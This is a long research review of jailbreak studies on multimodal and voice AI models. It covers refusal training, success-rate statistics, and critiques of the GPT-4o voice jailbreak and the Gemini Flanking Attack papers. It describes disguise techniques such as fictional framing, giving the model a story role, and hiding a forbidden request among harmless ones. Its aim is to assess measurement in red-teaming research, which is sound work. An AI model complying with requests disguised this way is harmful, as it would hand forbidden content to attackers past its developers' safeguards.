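# Semi-automated jailbreak prompts for multimodal AI models, and the gap between what models say and what they do

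## How jailbreak prompts for multimodal models are made and scored

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its policy forbids, such as instructions for a crime. The word comes from mobile phones, where it meant getting around the restrictions Apple had built into the iPhone (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, 2026). Research on jailbreaking AI began with text-only language models. Many models now also accept images, audio or video, and these are called multimodal models. Those that take speech or other sound are called audio-language models. A forbidden request can reach a multimodal model as a spoken sentence or as words in a picture.

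Researchers and companies write jailbreaks partly to find out what can go wrong, and call this work red teaming. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add that red teaming can turn up problems nobody had thought to look for. Companies also use the attacks to repair their models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tests its GPT-6 Astra model with jailbreaks from inside and outside the company, fixes the problems it finds, and re-runs jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still fail. On its evaluations of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. People also use figures like these to rank models and attacks, though such comparisons are harder to make than they seem.

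### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse after its main training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) describes the basic method, in which developers continue training the model on harmful queries, each paired with a refusal as the correct answer. The model picks up cues in the wording of those queries. Some of these cues are harmless, so the model also refuses innocent questions that contain them.

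Jailbreaks exploit a model's tendency to mistake harmful requests for safe ones. Under refusal training, the model has to judge whether each request is safe or unsafe from the way the user words it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material when it was written in neutral engineering language. The model refused to give the same details when the wording sounded slightly more like someone with a plan. Deliberately disguising a harmful request can presumably have a larger effect than this small change in tone.

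Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI responded by training models on the safety of their answers. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer that stays within policy can still get a substantial one. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found this method safer than refusal training on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. No training method looks like a complete fix, though. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals on three small open models. No method met all three of the study's goals: refusals that rely on more than a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct. Companies therefore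 add outside checks, such as classifiers that screen conversations for forbidden content.

### How speech and images get in

Speech can reach a language model by two routes. In a chained pipeline, or cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and an ordinary text model answers it. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this arrangement for anyone who wants to run policy checks on the text before the model replies. The other route produces no transcript to inspect. As Liu, Cui and colleagues explain in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024), an encoder compresses the sound or image into a list of numbers, and a connecting module converts those numbers into the form in which the language model normally receives words.

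Models that take speech directly can behave much like pipelines that transcribe it first. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared such models with pipelines built around the same language model. On sorting news stories into topics, a model called Ultravox agreed with its matching pipeline almost every time (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, diverged much more from its pipeline. So some audio-language models do something close to transcribing internally, and for those, safety training on text might carry over to speech.

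To a large extent it does. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied five models that each consist of a speech front end attached to a safety-trained text model. They used a score that is positive when a model leans toward opening its answer with a refusal and negative when it leans toward complying. Then they removed, at one point in the network at a time, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing it at a middle layer of the text model took the average score on harmful requests from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the matching signal where the audio enters changed the score by only 0.013. Refusal of spoken requests thus depends mostly on what the text model brought with it. (The score is only a proxy. In one of the five models, a similar drop produced no harmful answers at all.)

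*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that take images and text, and found that refusal depends mainly on the text. In one test, a neutral question asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed, so any harm had to come from the image. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models when the image was a harmful picture, and from 61% to 100% when it contained the harmful request in writing. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10.4% of the time with harmful pictures and 61.7% with written requests. The models can evidently read and refuse a harmful request written in an image, but they often comply when the image shows a harmful scene without words.

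Part of the explanation may be that good safety training data for multimodal models are scarce, as *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, a 2026 paper on image-and-text models, notes. Another possible explanation comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which reports that sound enters the language model inside Audio Flamingo 3 in a region far from the one where text training set the boundary between answering and refusing. The paper did not find this pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni, so it does not hold for all audio-language models.

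Models normally refuse forbidden requests that are spoken aloud, too. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same requests as text and as speech. Without any jailbreak, every open model in the test and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of them. Google's Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech than in text, rejecting 92.1% of the English requests in clean audio and 82.5% in text. Jailbreaks that built up over several turns reduced refusals far more than speech did. They pushed refusal of text requests below 15% for most models, and also lowered refusal of spoken requests, though by less. Developers have also begun to train for speech specifically. OpenAI says it trained its GPT-Live voice models for safety with the same infrastructure as its flagship models, and that it checks inputs and outputs during the conversation.

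### The steps of an attack study

Most studies of jailbreaks follow roughly the same sequence.

1. **Choose forbidden questions.** Researchers often take them from a public list. The list matters more than one might think. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten questions that an earlier study had filed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering them would clearly have broken the rules in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline.
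2. **Disguise them.** Two common strategies are narrative framing, which presents the request as part of a fiction, and content dilution, which places it among harmless material.
3. **Render them.** The disguised request stays as text, goes through a speech synthesiser, or becomes an image.
4. **Send them to the target,** the model under attack. Some researchers develop a prompt on one model and then try it on another. Success on the second model is called transfer.
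5. **Judge the answers.** The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer breaks the policy. Judges make mistakes, and these feed straight into the results.
6. **Revise.** The attacker rewrites the prompts that failed and sends them again. Some studies skip this step.

### Who does the work

In a hand-written attack, people come up with both the strategy and the wording. In an automated attack, software writes, tries and revises the prompts without human involvement. In a semi-automated attack, people do some of the steps, usually choosing the strategy, and software does the rest.

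| Step | Hand-written | Semi-automated | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | People | Usually people | Software, within human instructions |
| Wording | People | People or software | Software |
| Judging | People or software | People or software | Software |
| Revising | People, if anyone | People or software | Software |

The middle column is broad because researchers use "semi-automated" loosely. One team might devise a disguise, have a language model produce a hundred versions of it, and read all the answers themselves. Another might write every prompt by hand and have a model grade the answers; strictly, its prompts are hand-written and only its procedure is semi-automated. A third might automate both the writing and the grading. The Flanking Attack, a University of Sydney voice attack on Google's Gemini, used Gemini itself as the automated judge. Software can also propose attacks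 for people to refine and check, which *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) calls hybrid. The label alone doesn't show which steps the software did, so it helps to check.

The main reason to automate red teaming is that manual work does not scale, since it takes skilled people, planning and a lot of time, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) observes. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 works on automated methods, and stress that a human still frames the task in the automated ones. They also tested 22,500 attacks on five targets, changing only the instructions and keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often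 when they spelled out a definition of harm.

### Two rates

The usual result of all this is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge says the attack worked. In the notation of Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, slightly simplified, there are $n$ harmful requests, the attack turns request $i$ into $\tilde{x}_i$, and the target $M$ answers with $M(\tilde{x}_i)$. The judge $E$ returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise:

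$$\text{Attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i))$$

If a study disguises 40 harmful requests and the judge marks 14 of the answers as unsafe, the rate is 14/40, or 35%.

A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% and be useless. Studies of defences therefore need the benign refusal rate too, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. With $m$ harmless requests, and $R_j$ equal to 1 if the model refuses request $j$ and 0 if it answers:

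$$\text{Benign refusal rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j$$

Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate in the example from 35% to 10%, but the model then refuses 11 of 50 harmless requests instead of 2. The benign refusal rate rises from 4% to 22%, and whether that is a good trade depends on who uses the model.

### One try or the best of many

The attack success rate counts requests, whatever the number of attempts behind each one. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail now and work a minute later. If a study sends each prompt $K$ times and counts a success when any answer is unsafe, a prompt with chance $p$ of working on one try succeeds with probability

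$$1-(1-p)^K$$

provided the tries are independent. This grows very quickly.

| Chance on one try | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real case, in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set-up and found that the new attack had 392 answers per question to pick from, while the rival had one. The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them cannot show which attack is better.

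Plugging the average one-try rate into the formula doesn't fix such a comparison either. Suppose 20% of attacks on each of two models succeed on a single try. Every question has a 20% chance of working on the first model, while on the second a fifth of the questions always work and the rest never do. With 50 tries per question, the first model's rate climbs to nearly 100% and the second's stays at 20%. Converting one kind of rate into the other requires the success chance of each question, which papers rarely give.

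Scoring an attack by the best of many tries, as Feng and colleagues do for two of their five audio attacks, is reasonable when the concern is an attacker who can keep asking. A fair comparison then requires asking the undisguised question just as many times. For Llama 2 7B Chat, Chu and colleagues had reported that 31% of a set of plain questions worked on one try, and that the strongest of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% when they counted the best of about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain questions 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up, and reached 83% without a jailbreak. They used a different judge, which may account for the remaining five-point difference.

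## A hand-written attack on GPT-4o's voice mode

Shen, Wu and colleagues tried to jailbreak GPT-4o with spoken prompts in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced the model. For *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024), they wrote the prompts, ran the conversations and judged the answers themselves, using software mainly to read the prompts aloud.

The success rates they found are out of date. OpenAI has since released two new generations of ChatGPT's voice feature, Advanced Voice Mode and then GPT-Live, which became the default in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), users could still choose the oldest kind of voice mode then, but it ran on the much newer GPT-5.5 Instant. The Flanking Attack on Gemini reuses the narrative disguise, and Feng and colleagues still included narrative framing in the audio attacks they tested in 2026.

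### How the study worked

In May 2024 the voice mode was available only through the ChatGPT app, so the team could not run the test from a program. They tested six scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. For each scenario they drew five questions at random from an existing list, 30 in all. The list came from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with some of the same authors. That study also collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people were sharing online.

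A speech synthesiser turned each prompt into audio, and a laptop played it to a phone about 10 cm away in a quiet room. Synthetic speech keeps the speaker the same from one test to the next, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) warns that tests of this kind may miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other.

Two of the researchers labelled each response by whether it answered the forbidden question, and discussed any they were unsure about. An answer can pass that test without being much use to a criminal. One of the published successes is a bank robbery plan that recommends assembling a team and arranging a getaway driver, which is common knowledge. Shen and colleagues say the jailbroken answers gave more detailed steps than the answers to plain questions, but they support this with examples and did not score the level of detail.

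### The three results

The team first asked the questions without a jailbreak. GPT-4o answered 7 of the 30, a success rate of 0.233. They repeated this with three synthetic voices, one neutral, one female and one male, and each scenario's success rate stayed the same.

Next they took the five most effective text jailbreaks from *Do Anything Now*, which had reached success rates of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when typed. When read aloud, the same jailbreaks had an average success rate of 0.033, or 5 successes in 150 attempts.

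Then they wrote three prompts of their own, which used narrative framing and gave the model a role in the story. These worked on 22, 24 and 24 of the 30 questions, for an average success rate of 0.778.

The paper reports rates for each scenario. Converted back into counts, they look like this:

| Scenario | Plain question | Known text jailbreaks, read aloud | New fictional framings |
|---|---|---|---|
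| Illegal activity | 0 of 5 | 1 of 25 | 12 of 15 |
| Hate speech | 2 of 5 | 1 of 25 | 12 of 15 |
| Physical harm | 2 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 12 of 15 |
| Fraud | 1 of 5 | 1 of 25 | 14 of 15 |
| Pornography | 2 of 5 | 0 of 25 | 7 of 15 |
| Privacy violations | 0 of 5 | 0 of 25 | 13 of 15 |
| All | 7 of 30 (0.233) | 5 of 150 (0.033) | 70 of 90 (0.778) |

The framings helped most where plain questions had failed completely, and barely helped with pornography. They also worked in Chinese, where one scored 0.733, compared with 0.300 for plain questions.

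### Was it really a voice attack?

Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4o as a single model that interprets tone and emotion directly from sound. OpenAI had built such a model, but the app on the researchers' phones was very likely not using that ability yet. When OpenAI announced the model on 13 May in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), it released only text and image input and said the new voice mode would follow in "the coming weeks". Two days later, Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, explained that the app still used a chained pipeline, with a separate model to read the answers aloud. In late June, 9to5Google (2024) reported that OpenAI had delayed even a small trial of the new voice mode by at least a month. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Perturbation*, also class the system that Shen and colleagues attacked as a chained pipeline.

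So this was probably a text jailbreak, with the spoken prompt transcribed before it reached the model. The identical results for the three voices fit this explanation, since a transcript doesn't preserve the speaker's voice. They don't prove it, because OpenAI later found that GPT-4o's native audio version also behaved consistently across voices.

The study did not test the same prompts in typed form, so it cannot show whether speech made any difference. OpenAI's system card compares text and speech for the later version that did process sound directly. On OpenAI's existing safety tests, that version avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, and avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. These results don't show how it would have handled the fictional framings.

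### Why the old jailbreaks failed aloud

Text jailbreaks tend to be long. The five in this study averaged 422 words and took an average of 171 seconds to read aloud, while the new prompts averaged 25 words and eight seconds. A long reading has many pauses between sentences, and the app could mistake any of them for the end of the user's turn. In one published example, it started replying after the opening line and missed the forbidden question.

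Advanced Voice Mode had a similar weakness. OpenAI says the mode used silence to detect the end of a turn, so a brief pause could trigger a reply. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, and it waits when someone stops to think. A long recording would presumably have a better chance of being heard in full today. It would then have to get past newer safeguards, which OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says can interrupt an answer or end the conversation.

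Interruptions were probably the smaller problem. Most of the old jailbreaks got a short refusal even when the researchers attached a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 makes, so something was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text itself. *Do Anything Now* had found signs of the same thing in typed conversations. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the collected jailbreaks had success rates below 0.1, and the paper's authors suspected an undisclosed safeguard. It seems to have depended heavily on exact wording, since changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised the success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. If the voice mode was working from transcripts, a filter built for text would have covered it with little or no extra work.

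The comparison between old and new prompts is hard to interpret because the old ones were long and had been circulating online, where OpenAI could find them. The new ones were short and unfamiliar, and might have done better for those reasons alone. In a follow-up test, the team removed the story from one of the new prompts and kept only its reworded version of each question. This worked on 9 of the 30 questions, compared with 7 for asking plainly and 22 for the full prompt. Most of the gain over plain questions therefore came from the story, and little from the prompt being short and new.

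### Which baseline to use

The paper's abstract gives the main result as a rise in success rate from 0.033 to 0.778, roughly a 24-fold increase. But 0.033 is the rate for the old jailbreaks, which did worse than asking the forbidden questions with no jailbreak (0.233). Compared with using no jailbreak, the new attack raised the rate a little over threefold. That is still a large effect, at 54 percentage points rather than the 74 in the abstract's comparison.

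The 0.233 should also be read with caution, because a few of the questions are barely forbidden. One asks how to find websites that offer pornography, which anyone can learn from a search engine. The question list that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised had the same problem in its non-political categories. Its "adult content" category included a request for tips on using dating apps, and in some categories plain questions succeeded as much as 94% of the time. A model that answers such questions may be doing nothing wrong. Because the answers can count as successes with or without a jailbreak, dropping these questions would probably lower both rates but would not necessarily shrink the gap between them.

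### How much 30 questions can show

The usual margin of error for a rate assumes that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that tests of language models often have too few questions for this assumption, and recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred. In the illegal-activity row, for example, plain questions succeeded 0 times out of 5, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though five questions are too few to establish that the true rate is zero.

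The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that copes better with small samples. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ questions it runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Two of the new prompts scored 0.80 on 30 questions, which gives an interval of about 0.63 to 0.90. For plain questions, at 0.233, it is about 0.12 to 0.41. The two ranges are well apart, so the luck of which questions the team drew is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

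Finer comparisons are less reliable. A score of 4 out of 5 in a single scenario has an interval of 0.38 to 0.96, so the table gives little basis for ranking the scenarios. The paper also reports that an extra storytelling device raised the success rate for pornography from 0.400 to 0.600, but this is a difference of one answer out of five.

Pooling the three new prompts gives 70 successes out of 90, but this is weaker evidence than 90 different questions would provide, because all three prompts used the same 30 questions. A question that GPT-4o would answer under almost any disguise gets counted three times. The interval also doesn't account for labelling mistakes, which more questions would not necessarily fix.

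### What working by hand limited

The study took about 1,000 voice conversations over ten days. The three main conditions account for at least 330 of them: 90 for the plain questions in three voices, 150 for the old jailbreaks and 90 for the new prompts. Each conversation involved playing a recording to a phone and labelling the reply, so the team used only five questions per scenario.

It also left little room for repetition. The paper doesn't say how often the team tried each question, but the rates for individual prompts are all multiples of one fifth, as they would be with one try for each of five questions. With one try, the team couldn't distinguish a question that always gets an answer from one that gets an answer half the time. Trying each of the 30 questions 50 times with each of the three new prompts would have taken 4,500 conversations, or about 45 days at their pace. They noticed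 no updates to GPT-4o during their ten days, but could hardly have counted on that for 45. Adding questions would also have taken much longer, since a margin of error of five points either way on a rate of 0.80 requires about 250 questions per prompt.

The team had so few questions that they apparently used the same ones to develop the attack and to score it. They compared two ways of delivering one of their prompts, which scored 0.733 and 0.600, and used the better one for the main results. Choosing the better method and reporting its score on the same questions tends to inflate that score. A fresh set of questions would have avoided this, but would have required more days of testing on the phone.

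An advantage of labelling by hand is that the results don't depend on the quirks of an automated judge. But the two labellers had also created the attack, and they presumably knew which prompt had produced each answer. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before discussing a case. *Do Anything Now* reported agreement of 0.925, on a scale where 1 is perfect, among three people who sorted a sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. Deciding whether a half-fictional, hedged response answers a forbidden question is probably harder than sorting prompts.

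Shen and colleagues say they tested only three main prompts because they had to do everything through the app. They reported the attack to OpenAI before publishing, and planned to run a larger test once software could use the voice mode directly.

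## A semi-automated attack on Gemini by voice

Google's Gemini models accept MP3 recordings through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model, so researchers can attack Gemini by voice without a phone, a loudspeaker or a quiet room. In *'Do as I say not as I do'*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the API to test 2,100 prompts and reported an average attack success rate of 0.81.

Three of the four authors work at the University of Sydney and one at the University of Chicago. They first posted the paper in February 2025, and a later revision is titled *From Compliance to Exploitation*. The original title refers to Gemini giving answers that it then classified as violations.

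Chiu and colleagues' method, the Flanking Attack, places a forbidden request among harmless ones inside a fiction and delivers the prompt partly by voice. They acknowledge that the fictional framing follows Shen and colleagues, and that surrounding the request with harmless ones follows the Sandwich Attack, a 2024 method by Upadhayay and Behzadan. The Sandwich Attack surrounds a forbidden question with questions in several languages, while the Flanking Attack uses only English.

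### What people did and what software did

The team first ran about 100 trial attacks by hand and compared each answer with Google's usage policy themselves. This gave them a sense of what worked, but it was too slow for a large test, so they automated some of the work.

| Job | Done by |
|---|---|
| Running and checking the trial attacks | People |
| Choosing the scenarios and questions | People |
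| Devising the fictions | People |
| Sending prompts in batches | Software |
| Saving prompts and answers in a log | Software |
| First judging of the answers | Gemini |
| Further inspection of answers | People |

Chiu and colleagues describe no step in which a program writes a new jailbreak prompt or rewrites one that failed, although they present this as a way to generate prompts as well as assess them. The software generated only answers. In this report's terms, these are hand-written attacks in a semi-automated study, so the 0.81 is not evidence of how well software can write jailbreaks.

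The paper gives no timings and no success rate for the 100 manual trials, so it doesn't show whether the automation saved time, though it may well have saved a lot. The appendices contain example answers and judgements but no results for a manual method.

Comparing the two success rates wouldn't have been very informative anyway, because the trial attacks were presumably cruder than the final ones. A better test would be to have people and Gemini grade the same few hundred answers separately, and to record how long each took and how often they disagreed. The paper also doesn't report how many answers people inspected or how often they overruled Gemini.

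### Results with parts of the attack removed

The team chose seven scenarios from Google's policy and ran four versions of the attack, each with fewer parts than the one before. The last version contains only what they call the "plot". The plots in the appendix are just the forbidden questions turned into commands, so this version is close to asking with no jailbreak at all. In one published plot-only attempt, Gemini refused a bare instruction to give false medical advice.

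| Scenario | Questions listed | Full attack | No flanking | No flanking or "text prompt" | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Abuse and disruption of services | 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Circumventing safety filters | 1 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Harmful content | 4 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Misinformation | 4 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
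| Sexually explicit content | 2 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Privacy violations | 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Average as printed | | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Average recalculated | | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Success fell in all seven scenarios each time the team removed part of the attack. If flanking made no difference, and success in each scenario were as likely to rise as fall when the team added it, the chance of a rise in all seven would be 1 in 128. So the full attack very probably worked better than the version without flanking, at least as Gemini graded the answers.

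The low rates in the last column may be partly due to the wording. Several of the original questions are milder than the commands that replaced them. One asks what kind of content promotes discrimination, which a moderator might reasonably want to know, while the matching command tells the model to promote discrimination. A model would probably refuse the command more often. The study did not test the original questions, so some of the difference between 0.06 and 0.81 could come from the harsher wording of the baseline commands.

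### The last average

The printed average for the request-only version is 0.12, and the text of the paper repeats it. The seven rates give about half that:

$$\frac{0.13+0.04+0.08+0.10+0.00+0.00+0.05}{7}=\frac{0.40}{7}\approx 0.057$$

The other three averages are correct as simple means of their seven rates. Weighting the last one by the number of questions the appendix lists for each scenario gives 0.066, not 0.12. No sensible weighting reaches 0.12, because the highest of the seven rates is 0.13 and nearly all the weight would have to fall on illegal activities and harmful content.

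Either the average or at least one of the seven rates is wrong, and readers can't tell which from the paper. If the rates are right, the full version of the attack succeeded about 14 times as often as the bare request, while the printed averages imply about seven times.

### What the missing conditions hide

The team took parts away in a fixed order, with flanking always first to go. This shows how much flanking adds to a prompt that already has a fiction around it. It can't show how much flanking does without one, because no version of the attack uses flanking alone. Counting the setting, the character and the text prompt together as the fiction, the design looks like this:

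| | Without flanking | With flanking |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fiction | 0.06 | Not tested |
| With the fiction | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Everything in the paper is compatible with a missing rate of either 0.10 or 0.75. At 0.10, the harmless questions would be of little use unless the model had already accepted the fiction. At 0.75, they would account for most of the attack's success, and the fiction would add very little. Detecting fictional framings would help a great deal in the first case, but in the second it would be better to split a message into its separate requests and check each one.

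Even on top of the fiction, the size of flanking's contribution depends on how one counts. In percentage points, it added 24, which is less than the 29 that came from the text prompt. But flanking went in last, when there were fewer failures left to overturn. The share of remaining failures that a part turns into successes is

$$\frac{\text{rate after}-\text{rate before}}{1-\text{rate before}}$$

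On this measure, flanking comes first with 56%. The text prompt has 40%, and the setting and character together have 24%. Neither measure is wrong, but the choice between them would have mattered much less if the experiment had tested the parts in every combination.

It is also unclear what the text prompt was. In the method section, it consists of a setting, a character and a rule assuring the model that nothing is real. In the results, it is separate from the setting and the character, which the team kept when they removed it. The removed part should therefore be the assurance, but Chiu and colleagues describe what was lost as "specificity and directness", which is an odd description of an assurance. Readers therefore cannot confidently identify the part of the attack whose removal produced the largest drop in percentage points.

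### Did it matter that the prompts were spoken?

The design leaves this question open because no condition sends the same words as text. Shen and colleagues also left out this comparison, but they had to work through a phone app. Chiu and colleagues had an API that took both text and audio, so they could have added the comparison easily.

The 24-point gain may combine the effect of the harmless questions with the effect of speech. This would be the case if speech entered only with flanking, and the method section does describe the fiction as a text stage and flanking as a second, voice-based stage. But the condition labels in the results list only the ingredients, not whether Gemini read or heard them. The published examples don't settle the question, because the prompts are printed as text and the captions of two successful full attacks call them only "multi-modal".

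Speech could have weakened the attack. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested advanced text jailbreaks on end-to-end audio-language models, which process sound without transcribing it first, and found that the jailbreaks do not carry over easily to synthesised speech. Wang and colleagues later found that Gemini-3-Pro refused plain harmful requests more often in speech than in text. A typed Flanking Attack might therefore have scored higher than 0.81, though it might have scored lower if Google had put less work into protecting audio than text.

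*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024) had already made a text comparison. It attacked Gemini-1.5-Pro with a jailbreak designed for speech, and one of its baselines used the same trick in text. Such a baseline lets researchers measure how much of the result comes from the audio.

*AudioJailbreak* also proposes its own attack, which adds a specially computed sound to the user's speech. One such sound works for many different requests, and it can't be typed. The Flanking Attack's disguise is in the words, so the whole attack could be typed, as far as its paper describes it. Whether it should be called a voice attack depends on the comparison that the team did not make.

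### How many questions are behind the 2,100 prompts?

The test used 2,100 prompts but seems to have had far fewer different questions. The appendix lists 20, including five about illegal activities and only one about circumventing safety filters. The full set may have been somewhat larger, because a separate table gives one example question for each of the seven scenarios, and five of those are missing from the appendix's list.

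Most of the 2,100 are probably repeats, since the two published examples of judging each cover 50 answers to a single request. Repetition is still useful because Gemini can respond differently to the same wording. The paper prints two identically worded attempts from the version without flanking, and Gemini refused one and answered the other at length. Fifty tries can show how often each happens, but not how Gemini would respond to a different question.

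Chiu and colleagues don't say how they divided the 2,100 prompts among the scenarios and versions, but the printed rates rule out an even split across both. With seven scenarios and four versions, each cell of the results table would have 75 prompts. Then 58 successes would give a rate of 0.77 and 59 would give 0.79, so the 0.78 for sexually explicit content would be impossible, as would the 0.30 for circumventing safety filters. Perhaps all 2,100 belong to the full attack, with 300 for each scenario. That would fit the way Chiu and colleagues pair the number with the 0.81, but then the other three versions must have used additional prompts that the total leaves out.

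All this affects how precise the 0.81 is. As in the GPT-4o study, repeated answers to one question count for less than answers to different questions. A standard correction, for $n$ answers in groups of $m$, gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a question always gets the same result. Taking the generous reading, in which the full attack accounts for all 2,100 answers, and assuming 20 questions with 105 answers each, the Wilson intervals are:

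| Similarity within a question ($\rho$) | Effective sample size | 95% interval for 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,100 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| 0.2 | about 96 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.59 to 0.93 |

The true $\rho$ is unknown but probably not 0. In the two published batches, Gemini counted 37 violations out of 50 for one request and 49 out of 50 for another, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. An interval close to the one in the middle row seems plausible, and even with that interval, the attack clearly works far better than a bare request.

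The rates for single scenarios are much less reliable. The appendix has just one question on circumventing safety filters, and the batch with 49 violations comes from it. That batch has a rate of 0.98, but the results table gives 0.84. Other questions, further batches or corrections by the human inspectors could each explain the difference, but a reader can't reconstruct the 0.84 from the published material. Each scenario's rate is based on so few questions that there is little point in asking why Gemini resisted one scenario better than another.

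### What counted as a success

Some of the answers that Chiu and colleagues present as successful attacks would be of little use to a criminal. When they asked for help setting up a fraudulent business alongside a request for a cake recipe, Gemini combined the two into a "phishing bakery" and proposed a cake infected with malware. An answer about fake identity documents contains only a few general remarks, such as that a forger would need a good scanner and printer. Like Shen and colleagues, Chiu and colleagues did not score how detailed or accurate the answers were.

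The examples also suggest that flanking might make answers less detailed. For the same bank robbery request, Gemini's plan without flanking set out a crew and three phases, with tasks for each member. With flanking, Gemini gave a shorter, vaguer plan between other instructions. These are single examples and may not be typical, but a model that has to answer several questions at once might well answer each in less detail. Flanking could then raise the success rate while making the answers less useful to an attacker, and a yes-or-no judgement would show only the higher success rate.

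The attack also failed in more than one way. Sometimes Gemini refused in words. In one case it treated the requests as ideas for a game and asked to hear more about the fraudulent business, without explaining how to set one up. At other times Google's API returned no answer. The paper's last appendix shows such a case, in which the system withheld the text after rating the probability of dangerous content as medium and that of sexual content, hate speech and harassment as negligible.

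A study's success rate can depend on whether it counts these blanks. If 20 out of 100 attempts come back empty and 60 of the others succeed, the success rate is 60% with the blanks and 75% without them. The published rates also don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by the filter, although the two would need different fixes.

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* found that Gemini-1.5-Pro reliably resisted plain harmful questions, and attributed this to a safety filter that checked requests for openly harmful content. If Chiu and colleagues faced a similar filter, their low success rates for bare requests might reflect the filter more than Google's training of the model. The Flanking Attack could then have succeeded largely by getting requests past the filter to a model that would answer them.

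Chiu and colleagues argue for a broader explanation, that Gemini relies on surface cues and can't analyse meaning deeply enough to see through a fiction. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and one result counts against it, because Gemini, acting as judge, recognised most of the answers in the two published batches as violations. The team also put the forbidden request in a fixed position among the others, on the theory that filters would be less likely to catch it there. They never tried another position, so they have no evidence that position matters.

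### Was it the first voice jailbreak?

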